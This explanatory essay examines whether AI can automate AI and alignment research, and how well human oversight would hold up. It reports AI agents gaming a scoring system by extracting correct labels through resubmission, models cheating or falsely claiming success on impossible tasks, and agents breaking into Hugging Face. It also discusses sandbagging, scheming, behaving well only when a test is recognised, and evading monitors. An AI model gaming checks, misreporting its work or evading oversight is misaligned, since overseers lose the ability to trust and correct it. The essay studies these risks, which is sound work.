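Here *a* is the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and *s* is how many times faster AI does that share. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks when people do all of it, one step after another. If AI takes over 90 weeks of the work and does it 100 times as fast, that part takes 0.9 weeks. The other ten weeks of work still take ten weeks, so the project takes 10.9 weeks, about nine times as fast. If AI takes over 99 weeks of the work, the project takes 1.99 weeks, about 50 times as fast. If AI takes over everything, the project takes one week, 100 times as fast.

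In this example, going from 99% to 100% only doubles the speed, because the last week of human work takes about as long as all of the AI's work. The last step makes a much bigger difference when the AI is faster.

| Share automated | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is 10,000 times as fast | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 99 | 100 |
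| 100% | 100 | 10,000 | No limit |

A company that still has ten weeks of human work gains almost nothing from the faster AI, while a company with no human steps becomes 100 times faster. The benefit of removing the last person therefore grows as AI improves, even if her work stays the same. Removing her would double the company's speed with the slower AI and multiply it by about 100 with the faster one.

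Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* quotes Toner and colleagues as expecting that the gain over human-only research could reach tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold as AI does more of the work. Tenfold and hundredfold gains match the formula's limits for 90% and 99% automation, and a thousandfold gain would require 99.9%.

By the same arithmetic, a tool that makes one step much faster may speed up the whole job only modestly. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which is about hardware design, gives the example of AI that produces candidate designs 20 times as fast as before. If producing them took a fifth of the total time, the whole job goes only 1.235 times as fast.

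### Ways around the bottleneck

The formula assumes that the work keeps the same steps in the same proportions. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) calls this assumption outdated even for computers, and companies can rearrange people's work too. Suppose that in the 100-week project, nine engineers spent 90 weeks writing code and a senior researcher then spent ten weeks reviewing it. Once AI writes the code, the engineers can help with the review. If all ten people finish it in one week, the project takes 1.9 weeks, and the speed-up rises from nine to more than 50 without any further automation. This works for reviewing code because people can divide the reading, but it works less well for deciding which project to do next, since ten people may take longer than one.

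The company could also redesign the work so that the senior researcher reviews only a tenth of the code. That saves the same nine weeks, but nobody reads the other nine-tenths. The formula gives both changes the same score, although only the first preserves the oversight.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the formula to AI-assisted work and treats the new part of a task as the part that needs a person. On this view, more agents cannot speed up the new part, but they let a person get through more routine work in the same time. The Anthropic researchers who try ten ideas at a time with Claude do something similar, since they still make one choice, but from ten results.

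The human share could also keep shrinking without ever reaching zero. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks, some of which only people can do. Each improvement in AI shrinks the human share by some percentage, so a little always remains. This need not rule out an intelligence explosion, though the paper notes that it "may at first seem" to. Under the formula, the highest possible speed-up would go from 10 to 20 to 40 and keep rising if each doubling in the quality of AI halved the human share, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. A company could therefore speed up indefinitely and always have some work for people, depending on how quickly the human share shrank.

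### When better software means more researchers

When AI does AI research, the work can make the AI itself faster. In March 2026, the researcher Andrej Karpathy asked an AI agent to speed up the training of Nanochat, his small chatbot. He had already spent months cutting the training time to just over two hours. Within about a week, the agent had cut it to 99 minutes, an 18% improvement, while Karpathy, by his own account, "didn't touch anything." The agent made ordinary changes that he had missed, such as better starting values. Nanochat is a small model, and the agent was not improving itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve came closer to a feedback loop when it sped up the training of Gemini, Google's main language model, by 1%.

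Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) examined the complete loop in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research group Forethought. They started from the point where AI does all the research. Doubling the software's efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Progress accelerates if the additional researchers more than make up for good ideas getting harder to find.

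A number called the returns to research effort, or *r*, describes this balance. It is roughly how many times the quality of software doubles when research effort doubles once. Suppose software has just doubled in quality, giving the company twice as much research labor. If *r* is 2, the company needs only about 1.4 times as much labor to keep up the old pace, so progress speeds up. If *r* is 0.5, it needs four times as much, so progress slows down. If *r* is exactly 1, it needs twice as much, so the pace stays the same.

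Chan, Winter and colleagues, whose September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion also has Eth and Davidson among its authors, give the equation behind this:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

*A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the amount of research labor. The exponent λ describes how much additional labor helps, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. When AI does all of the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises over time if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if *r*, which is λ divided by β, is above 1.

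Progress would not accelerate without the extra AI labor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Eth and Davidson's work among the studies whose estimates imply that software progress slows if the research workforce stays the same size.

Chan, Winter and colleagues take their estimates of *r* from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. The central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. But two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1, and the widest runs from about 0.4 to 2.7.

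That uncertainty matters a great deal. Software improvements now double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If *r* is about 1.4, the average of the three fields, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. The table compares this case with two others that have the same β and a smaller λ. All three values of *r* fall inside the widest interval.

| Returns (*r*) | First doubling | Second doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings |
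|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 3.4 months | About 2 weeks | 17 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| 0.6 | 4.5 months | 5.9 months | 3.3 years | 12.5 years |

In the first case, after about a year and a half, AI would be progressing more than ten times as fast as it does today. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. In the last case, progress would fade even though AI had replaced every researcher.

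### What could slow the loop

Eth and Davidson wrote the September paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, OpenAI's Pachocki, and Anthropic's Clark, among others. They argue that evidence they call preliminary and mixed suggests automating AI research could compress years of advances into months or less.

Part of the paper's argument is the size of the AI workforce. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tests, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by that average gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while leading companies employ thousands. The paper allows for an error of a factor of ten either way, and assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems. OpenAI would also have to take the chips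 for this work away from paying customers. Toner says in the Hindustan Times article that customer demand may slow AI-driven research because data centers have limited capacity.

Twenty million researchers would also duplicate one another's work, and some problems have to be solved in order. The paper acknowledges that economists have tested models like this one against growth of a few percent a year, far slower than an explosion.

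Experiments also need computing power. If they need more and more of it as the largest models grow, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows whether they do. An experiment on a small model may reveal little about a large one, but researchers already make some useful predictions from very small models, and AI might get better at this.

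Time is harder to save. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes a long time to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model. A frontier model's training run can last three months or more. If research moved ten times faster than it does today, the field would make what is now two and a half years of progress during a three-month run. Developers could keep improving a finished model instead of training a new one, or find ways to train faster, but Chan, Winter and colleagues say it is unclear how much either would help.

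The historical estimates of *r* may also be too high. They come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some methods help only very large models, so some of the progress credited to better ideas may have come from more chips. But the estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. They may also understate the value of smarter researchers, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers using the author lists of published papers, which could make their result too high or too low.

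Even if *r* is above 1 today, it must eventually fall below 1, because computing has physical limits. The projection of a tenfold pace depends on *r* holding steady while software becomes more than 300 times better. Ho and Whitfill themselves argue that the debate rests on weak data and poorly specified models, and they want experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a company gives its teams random amounts of research labor and computing power to see which makes more difference. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both.

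### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They define "self-sustaining acceleration" as AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in staff or computing power for training. This is a weaker condition than their definition of an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. Chan, Winter and colleagues use "explosion" for a less extreme case, in which years of progress happen in months.

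Their calculation follows one cycle of the feedback loop. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, so doubling the effort roughly doubles the efficiency, which adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To sustain the loop, those 4.5 points must double the productivity of the next round of research, which requires a gain of about 15% per point.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of about 9% per point. The survey figure is probably too high, and research effort includes computing power for experiments as well as staff productivity.

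But an average can hide a rising trend. If each of the first eight points had added 3% and each of the last eight had added 15%, the total would still be about fourfold, and the latest models would already be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing.

The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate they list, which covers every stage of training, has the efficiency of algorithms growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that number in their formula, the threshold drops to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. The threshold could also be higher than calculated. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, each unit of effort is achieving less, which raises the threshold.

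The calculation also came before METR reported in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, so the September result may not describe the newest models. The doubling does not prove that the loop now sustains itself, since Anthropic was still adding people and chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who cite an earlier version of the calculation, agree that the gains had not reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably getting close.

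Passing the threshold might bring only what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt." Suppose that two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by 49.5%. Making it cheaper still saves almost nothing more until AI can also improve the other process. Some improvements also run out quickly. For example, code that already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip can become at most twice as fast.

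A spurt could also be narrow. AI can test an optimization quickly, so it may improve fast at tasks like programming and mathematics but slowly at work whose results are harder to judge. Faster progress in AI research would then do much less for the rest of the economy.

### Which conclusions need full automation?

The projection of a tenfold pace within 18 months does depend on AI replacing human researchers, because it assumes that the whole research workforce grows with the quality of the software. If people must always do 1% of the work and their number stays the same, research could go at most 100 times as fast as it would with people alone, however fast the AI became. At that limit, labor would stop growing while ideas kept getting harder to find, and at the projection's value of β, each doubling of software quality would take about twice as long as the one before. A fixed human step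 would therefore make the acceleration temporary, though a speedup of up to a hundredfold could still be very dangerous.

AI that only assists researchers is enough to create much of the danger from speed. The 15% threshold depends on how much a better model adds to research, whether it replaces researchers or helps them. A large enough gain could make progress accelerate without any new staff, at least until the remaining human work became the bottleneck. In a separate feedback loop, better assistants bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help produce better assistants. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this is already happening at AI companies. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite work by Davidson and others, which finds that automating both software and hardware research quickly enough could, in principle, cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard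 to automate.

Replacing human researchers also does not guarantee the explosion that Good expected. If *r* were below 1, progress would slow down. A company in that position would have more time to examine each new model, but it might no longer employ anyone who knew how to do so.

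## Can AI take over alignment research?

The strongest reply to worries about replacing researchers is that AI could replace safety researchers too. If agents made capability research ten times as fast while people still did all the alignment research, alignment would fall further behind every month. Automating both might let alignment keep up. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls combining automated capability research with slow, scarce human safety researchers "a recipe for disaster," unless alignment turns out to need little work or developers hold back. On this view, a company that has already handed its capability research to AI could increase the risk by insisting that people do the safety work.

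The reply depends on AI doing good alignment research and on people being able to tell that it has.

### Leike's proposal and the Superalignment team

Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed this strategy in 2022 in *Alignment MVP*. An MVP, or minimal viable product, is the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Leike wanted an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable ones. It would not need to be smarter than the best human experts, use the internet or reveal everything it knew.

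He argued that judging an idea is often easier than coming up with one. A researcher who can recognize a good proposal could ask a model for a hundred or even a million and keep the best. If people can't recognize a good alignment proposal even with AI help, they will also struggle to adopt good proposals from other people.

The main drawback, which Leike also described, is that a system that speeds up alignment research might speed up AI progress in general by even more, because most of the daily work in experimental alignment research resembles other machine learning research. He expected machine learning research to become automated anyway once models were capable enough, in which case his plan would not change the overall pace. A reply to his proposal, in *A minimal viable product for alignment*, agreed that getting good research out of early AI systems was very important. But it warned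 that delegation could fail in many ways and considered direct alignment research about equally important, partly because working on a task is a good way to learn how to automate it.

In August 2022, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set the goal of building an aligned system that could help solve all other alignment problems. The next year, the company created its Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. The team aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent systems within four years, according to *Jan Leike*, a wiki biography. That July, Leike said in an AXRP interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that he expected ordinary progress in machine learning to automate the design and running of experiments. He said his team's job was to automate deciding what to investigate, from broad research directions down to which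 script to run next.

The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had left the company. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he helped test the idea with much better models.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. Wen and colleagues gave AI agents a small version of this problem, in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. Suppose that, when predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, a small model is right 60% of the time and a larger model trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. The agents have to train the larger model using only the small model's labels, many of which are wrong.

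The study measured success as the "performance gap recovered," or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

In the example, a student that reached 70% would have a PGR of 0.5, because it had closed half of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, equivalent to 64.6% in the example. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem in parallel, sharing code and findings. Within five days they reached 0.97, equivalent to 79.4%. Their work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

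The comparison favors the agents. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would have worked 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. The people were also adjusting others' methods instead of looking for new ones. The agents could submit answers to the scoring system as often as they liked, so some of their score came from picking the best of many attempts.

To find out how much of the gain was real, the team tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding tasks not used to develop them. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code. The team also tried one of the stronger methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training systems, where it improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect that they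 applied the method poorly, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents started with.

Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct. In coding, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, which made the teacher and the student unnecessary. They also extracted correct labels from the scoring system by changing one answer, resubmitting and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

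People still chose the problem and the measure, and they gave each agent a different, loosely worded research direction. Agents without assigned directions soon settled on a few approaches and scored lower. Leike's claim about judging ideas held up, at least at this scale, since the researchers spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. They expect understanding and checking to get harder if developers reward agents only for results.

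### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

A second experiment at Anthropic, published in August 2026, was closer to everyday safety work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to fix ten known faults in small, openly available models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing.

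For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature and proposed ways to retrain the model. They tested each method with about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, shared the results and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to train the model on answers from a stronger one. A method's score on each benchmark was how much of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect result it closed. Its overall score was the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any one of them fails to improve.

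The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). Chen and colleagues report 82% for deception. In all ten cases, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Only people's decision to measure the fault in several ways kept the agents in the main experiment from finding fixes that worked on just one test. When the team scored agents on a single test of prompt injection, the agents' best method closed 71% of the gap on that test, but it closed 2% on a second test and made the model 12% worse on a third.

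The fixes also had side effects. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general abilities, but their check could miss drops as large as 11 to 13 points. The winning methods lowered instruction-following scores in all ten cases, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these losses could be due to chance, but probably not all ten.

For comparison, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each published on at least one of the ten faults. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

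The study does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their proposals once the team had implemented them, while the agents tried about 150 methods per fault and learned from each result. On three of the seven faults, no human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero, a problem that one round of feedback might have fixed.

Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the result. If all 150 methods were equally good and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. A fairer test would let the researchers run experiments and revise, or would count only the agents' first ideas.

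The experiment is better evidence about cost. An agent used about $4 of computing an hour, while the researchers earned $150. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

It is less clear whether people should also tell the agents where to start. In the August study, 30 runs that began with a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose for themselves. Assigned directions helped a great deal in the weak-to-strong study, but they were vague, while the human ideas in the August study were detailed proposals. Wen and colleagues had also found that giving agents specific ideas in advance, in their case from Claude, led to worse results.

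A monitoring system flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In two-thirds of those cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods that the study reported as successes came from cheating. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor used the same model as the agents, and the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The most ambitious test came closest to Leike's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data and raised the model's score on an automated safety audit to 65%. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet optimized for that same audit, so the score is weaker evidence than success on an unseen test. The early version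 had also received some alignment training before Sonnet began.

### Is safety research harder to automate?

In both experiments, agents had a score to improve. Carlsmith divides research by how people can check it, and these experiments fit his simplest category, "number go up," in which a method either improves a measurement or doesn't. In what he calls normal science, researchers also have to interpret results and decide which experiment to run next, but new data can prove them wrong. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue about whether a claim is right, at least until after they have to act on it.

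Alignment research includes improving metrics, normal science, and conceptual work. Lowering a model's rate of deception on a benchmark is an example of the first, and finding out why it deceives is an example of the second. Deciding whether all the evidence shows that a much more capable model would be safe is largely conceptual, and people have a poor record of settling conceptual questions. Philosophers, for example, often agree about which papers are good but still disagree about the answers.

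Some features of alignment research make it easier to automate than this suggests. Carlsmith notes that researchers, unlike biologists, can run experiments on AI models at the speed of computers, and that alignment experiments often need less computing power than capability experiments. Developers also have a commercial reason to solve some of the same problems, since an agent that fakes test results is a nuisance in capability research too.

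But capability research usually has faster and safer feedback. A developer can train a model, test it and try again. The equivalent test for alignment would be to give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify." Alignment researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results predict what a powerful model would do when it could cause serious harm. Even safe tests can be slow. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

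A reader's comment on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests that capability research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on alignment. Developers can ultimately measure capability by something like revenue, but assessing alignment depends on human judgment, which may be faulty.

The experiments so far fit that view, since agents did best where researchers had good measurements, and capability research has more of those. Automating both kinds of research would therefore probably widen the gap at first, unless developers deliberately gave safety more agents, computing power and time. Carlsmith lists a shortage of these resources among the main ways the plan could fail, and admits he has no clever solution.

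He is more hopeful about using experiments to improve conceptual research. A developer could train a model without recent results in string theory, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to find those results and recognize that they were right. The developer could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of AI assistance help readers find them. Agents could run many such tests, but the tests could not show whether a technique that works on questions with known answers still works when nobody knows the answer.

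### Mistakes that people would miss

Agents could mislead their developers without meaning to. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, sets aside the possibility of sabotage and considers a developer that uses each generation of agents to assess whether the next one is safe. It argues that the assessment could look convincing and still be badly wrong.

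AI agents make different mistakes than people do. An agent testing whether a model secretly works against its developers might save the test in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model can see the name and behave well because of it. A human researcher probably wouldn't do that, so a human reviewer might not think to look for it. This mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it, but models can detect subtler clues that no reviewer would check.

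Training on human approval could teach an AI research partner to flatter its human colleague. It could also make the remaining mistakes harder to find, because agents would learn to avoid only the errors that reviewers catch. Bowkis and colleagues also cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of attempts. Developers caught those cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, but they would not have that knowledge about an open research question.

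The paper's most distinctive argument is that several studies together can be much weaker evidence than they seem if their errors are related. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of clearing a dangerous model by mistake. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten would clear a dangerous model would be about six in a million. But suppose the studies share an assumption about how models work, there is a 10% chance that it is false, and all ten fail if it is. The chance that all ten are wrong about a dangerous model is then at least 10%, even though each study may be no less reliable than before.

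Copies of one model would tend to share such assumptions. In the August experiment, Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, looked for cheating, and conducted and judged the safety audits. The scores came partly from fixed rules, which provided an independent check, but a full safety assessment could not rely on fixed rules alone.

Human scientists make shared mistakes too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light traveled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Science recovers from such errors because later work exposes them. Bowkis and colleagues worry that an error in alignment research could instead be exposed by a dangerous model that a developer has already released.

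The paper shows how automated research could be less reliable than human research, but it includes no experiment comparing the two. It does propose a useful experiment, in which a red team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and a blue team, with help from other agents, tries to find them.

The proposed remedies also need work. Developers could train agents on tasks people can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks they can't, but they would have no direct way to confirm that it had. They could break a hard judgment into easier ones, or have two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Existing versions of these techniques don't deal well with evidence that shares hidden assumptions. An agent could also replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture the same findings, which would give people less to check and fewer hidden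 connections to untangle.

### Do people have to trust the system first?

The obvious objection to having AI take over alignment research is that the plan is circular. To rely on an AI system's alignment research, developers must know that the system isn't working against them, but finding that out is part of the alignment problem.

The simplest reply is that people can check work from a source they don't trust. A mathematician can verify a stranger's proof, and Anthropic's researchers could tell, without trusting their agents, that a retrained model did better on a hidden benchmark. People can check a good deal of experimental work this way, but much less of the final judgment about safety, which has no benchmark.

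Checking an AI's work also cannot reveal what the AI left out. A system that wanted alignment research to fail could sandbag, meaning it could do competent but unimportant work and withhold its best ideas. Carlsmith thinks developers might be able to get useful research even from a system like that, if they could check every result, draw out its full ability and prevent it from doing harm in other ways. He finds this frightening and would accept it only as a temporary measure.

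Leike's remark that people have to judge human proposals too answers the charge of circularity better than it first appears to, but people rarely judge a colleague's work by the work alone. They also know that she is probably trying to get it right. Carlsmith gives the example of a manager whose code review would catch honest mistakes but miss bugs that an employee had hidden on purpose. The review works because the manager has other reasons to trust the employee. Developers have fewer such reasons with an AI system, so they need either better checks or better evidence about its aims.

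They can gather some of that evidence directly. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes tests in which a model acts as a research assistant inside an AI company. Evaluators compare how it behaves on safety research and on ordinary research, such as improving its mathematics, and they vary whether it is threatened with replacement. If the model did worse work only on the safety tasks, that would be a reason to distrust it. But a model that recognized the test could behave well until it was over.

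Another reply is that developers only need to trust a modest system at first. Carlsmith compares this to physics, where people could build an AI physicist without first doing all the physics they want from it. Similarly, developers might use fairly ordinary experiments to make an AI alignment researcher trustworthy, then use it for the harder conceptual problems. In 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, meaning secretly pursuing their own aims against their developers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face a year later make it harder to assume good behavior, though they seem to have been trying to pass a test rather than gain power.

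Each trusted system could then help to assess a slightly stronger one. This avoids the impossible task of assessing a much stronger system in one step, but every step adds some risk. If each assessment had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row were right would be about 60%. Later systems might catch earlier mistakes. But a misaligned system that passed its assessment would help to assess its successor, and would have the opportunity, and possibly a motive, to pass another misaligned system.

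Handing alignment research to AI requires some initial trust in the AI and a way to keep checking that trust, but it is not hopelessly circular. Carlsmith does not think that automating alignment research at the level of top human experts requires removing people from the process. The agents could work without waiting for approval while people reviewed the results and intervened when they found a problem. This would preserve the speed and much of the safety, as long as the reviewers could still recognize problems.

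## Oversight when people no longer do the work

Reviewers can catch problems in AI research only if they have the time to examine it and the knowledge to understand it. Automation can take away both. It can also leave fewer people able to object, and it can carry a flaw that everyone missed into the next model.

### Demand, capacity and the gap between them

Chan, Padarath and colleagues call the oversight that AI research needs "oversight demand" and people's ability to meet that demand "oversight capacity." Capacity covers expertise as well as resources such as staff time and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is the demand that goes unmet. If a team should check 100 experiments a week, has the staff to check 80 and checks 60, the gap is 40. Hiring would raise the team's capacity, but it would shrink the gap only if the team then checked more experiments.

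Automation can increase the need for oversight because agents may make more mistakes than people, and they produce more code, experiments and decisions to review. If AI progress speeds up, each decision also matters more, since the next model could be a much bigger advance than new models are today. Meanwhile, the capacity for oversight may fall, because a company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people to check the work. Those who remain may become less familiar with the code, have to decide in a hurry, or face results that rest on mathematics they don't know.

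Automation could also narrow the oversight gap. Researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it, agents can help build better monitoring tools, and a more reliable system needs less checking. Chan, Padarath and colleagues compare this kind of automation to programming languages. Few programmers now write the low-level instructions that a processor carries out, which lets them build more complex software that still does roughly what they intended. But compilers, which translate code into those instructions, rarely make mistakes, and nobody can yet say the same of AI agents. Researchers may also spend the time they save on making models more capable, which would increase the need for oversight again.

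### Fourteen measurements

The paper proposes 14 measurements to show which way this is going.

| Measurement | What it would show |
|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | How much of the work AI could take over |
| People, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether people still improve the results |
| Planted sabotage | How often a company's monitoring catches an AI system told to subvert research |
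| Misalignment tests | How prone models are to deceive, sabotage or cheat |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | How fast AI is improving |
| Staff surveys | How much researchers think AI speeds up their work, including oversight |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | How far AI shapes choices about training and release |
| Researchers' use of time | How many hours go into checking AI's work |
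| Defects in AI's work | How many faults get past review, and for how long |
| Subversion incidents | How often AI systems have tried to undermine real research |
| Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Whether enough skilled people remain to do the checking |
| Uses of computing power | How much goes to agents working inside the company |
| Computing's share of research spending | Whether spending is moving from people to machines |
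| Permission lists | What AI systems may do without human approval |

The record of defects comes closest to measuring the gap itself. A company would take a random sample of AI-written code and analyses, note what kind of review each received, and track what later went wrong. This is hard to do for research, because reasonable people disagree about what counts as a defect in an analysis, and some defects are found only years later. In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, suggests a simpler measure, which is how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognize how serious it is.

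Permission lists are easier to compile but can mislead, because a company may require human approval and then grant it automatically. Most of the 14 measurements would reveal a problem only after it had appeared, and the companies would collect most of the figures themselves.

### Thirty times as much to review

Suppose ten reviewers each spend 20 hours a week checking code, and the company makes 100 code changes a week, so each change gets two hours of review. If one change in 100 has a serious flaw and a two-hour review catches 80% of such flaws, a serious flaw gets through about once every five weeks.

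Agents then raise the output to 3,000 changes a week, with the same rate of flaws and the same ten reviewers. The reviewers could spend four minutes on each change, or they could keep spending two hours each on 100 changes picked at random and let the other 2,900 through unread. In the second case, about 29 serious flaws would get through every week. Output has grown 30-fold, but missed flaws have grown almost 150-fold, because reviewers used to read every change and now read one in 30. To keep missed flaws at their earlier number, the agents would have to make serious mistakes about 150 times less often than people did.

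A sensible company would review the riskiest changes first, and growth has so far usually been smaller than this. Still, reviewers show signs of being stretched. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Human comments per thousand lines fell by 64% on changes with detectable AI use and by 54% on other changes. If the number of comments had stayed the same while the code grew by 183%, the rate would have fallen by about 65%, so reviewers may be spreading the same amount of attention over more code. Comments are only a rough sign of attention, though, and private companies may work differently.

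The share of changes that got any human review fell much less. For changes without detectable AI use, it stayed at about 80%. The exception was accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter, where the share dropped from about 50% to under 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout. So in most of these projects, people still review the code but say less about it.

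*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes a formality when reviewers persistently have more material than they can handle, even though they remain accountable for errors. It borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they don't really control. According to *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026), software engineers report that checking AI's work sometimes takes more effort than the AI saved. A company in that position has to choose between reviewing the work properly and keeping the speed it adopted the agents for.

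### Knowledge that comes from doing the work

Hiring more reviewers helps only if they can tell good work from bad. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a system can make it harder to oversee, partly because the operators lose their skills. Bodkin and colleagues cite recent randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers had to learn a new programming library. Those who used AI were worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs than those who didn't, and on average they were not significantly faster.

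The experiments tested people learning something new. An experienced researcher who hands over familiar work may keep her judgment for years. Her successors may be at greater risk, because they never get the practice that gave her that judgment.

Some staff at AI companies say their understanding is already slipping. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said people were still reading the code a generation or so ago, but staff now have to ask a second copy of Astra to read what the first produced. These are individual remarks, so they don't show how common the problem is.

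### What the agents could not judge

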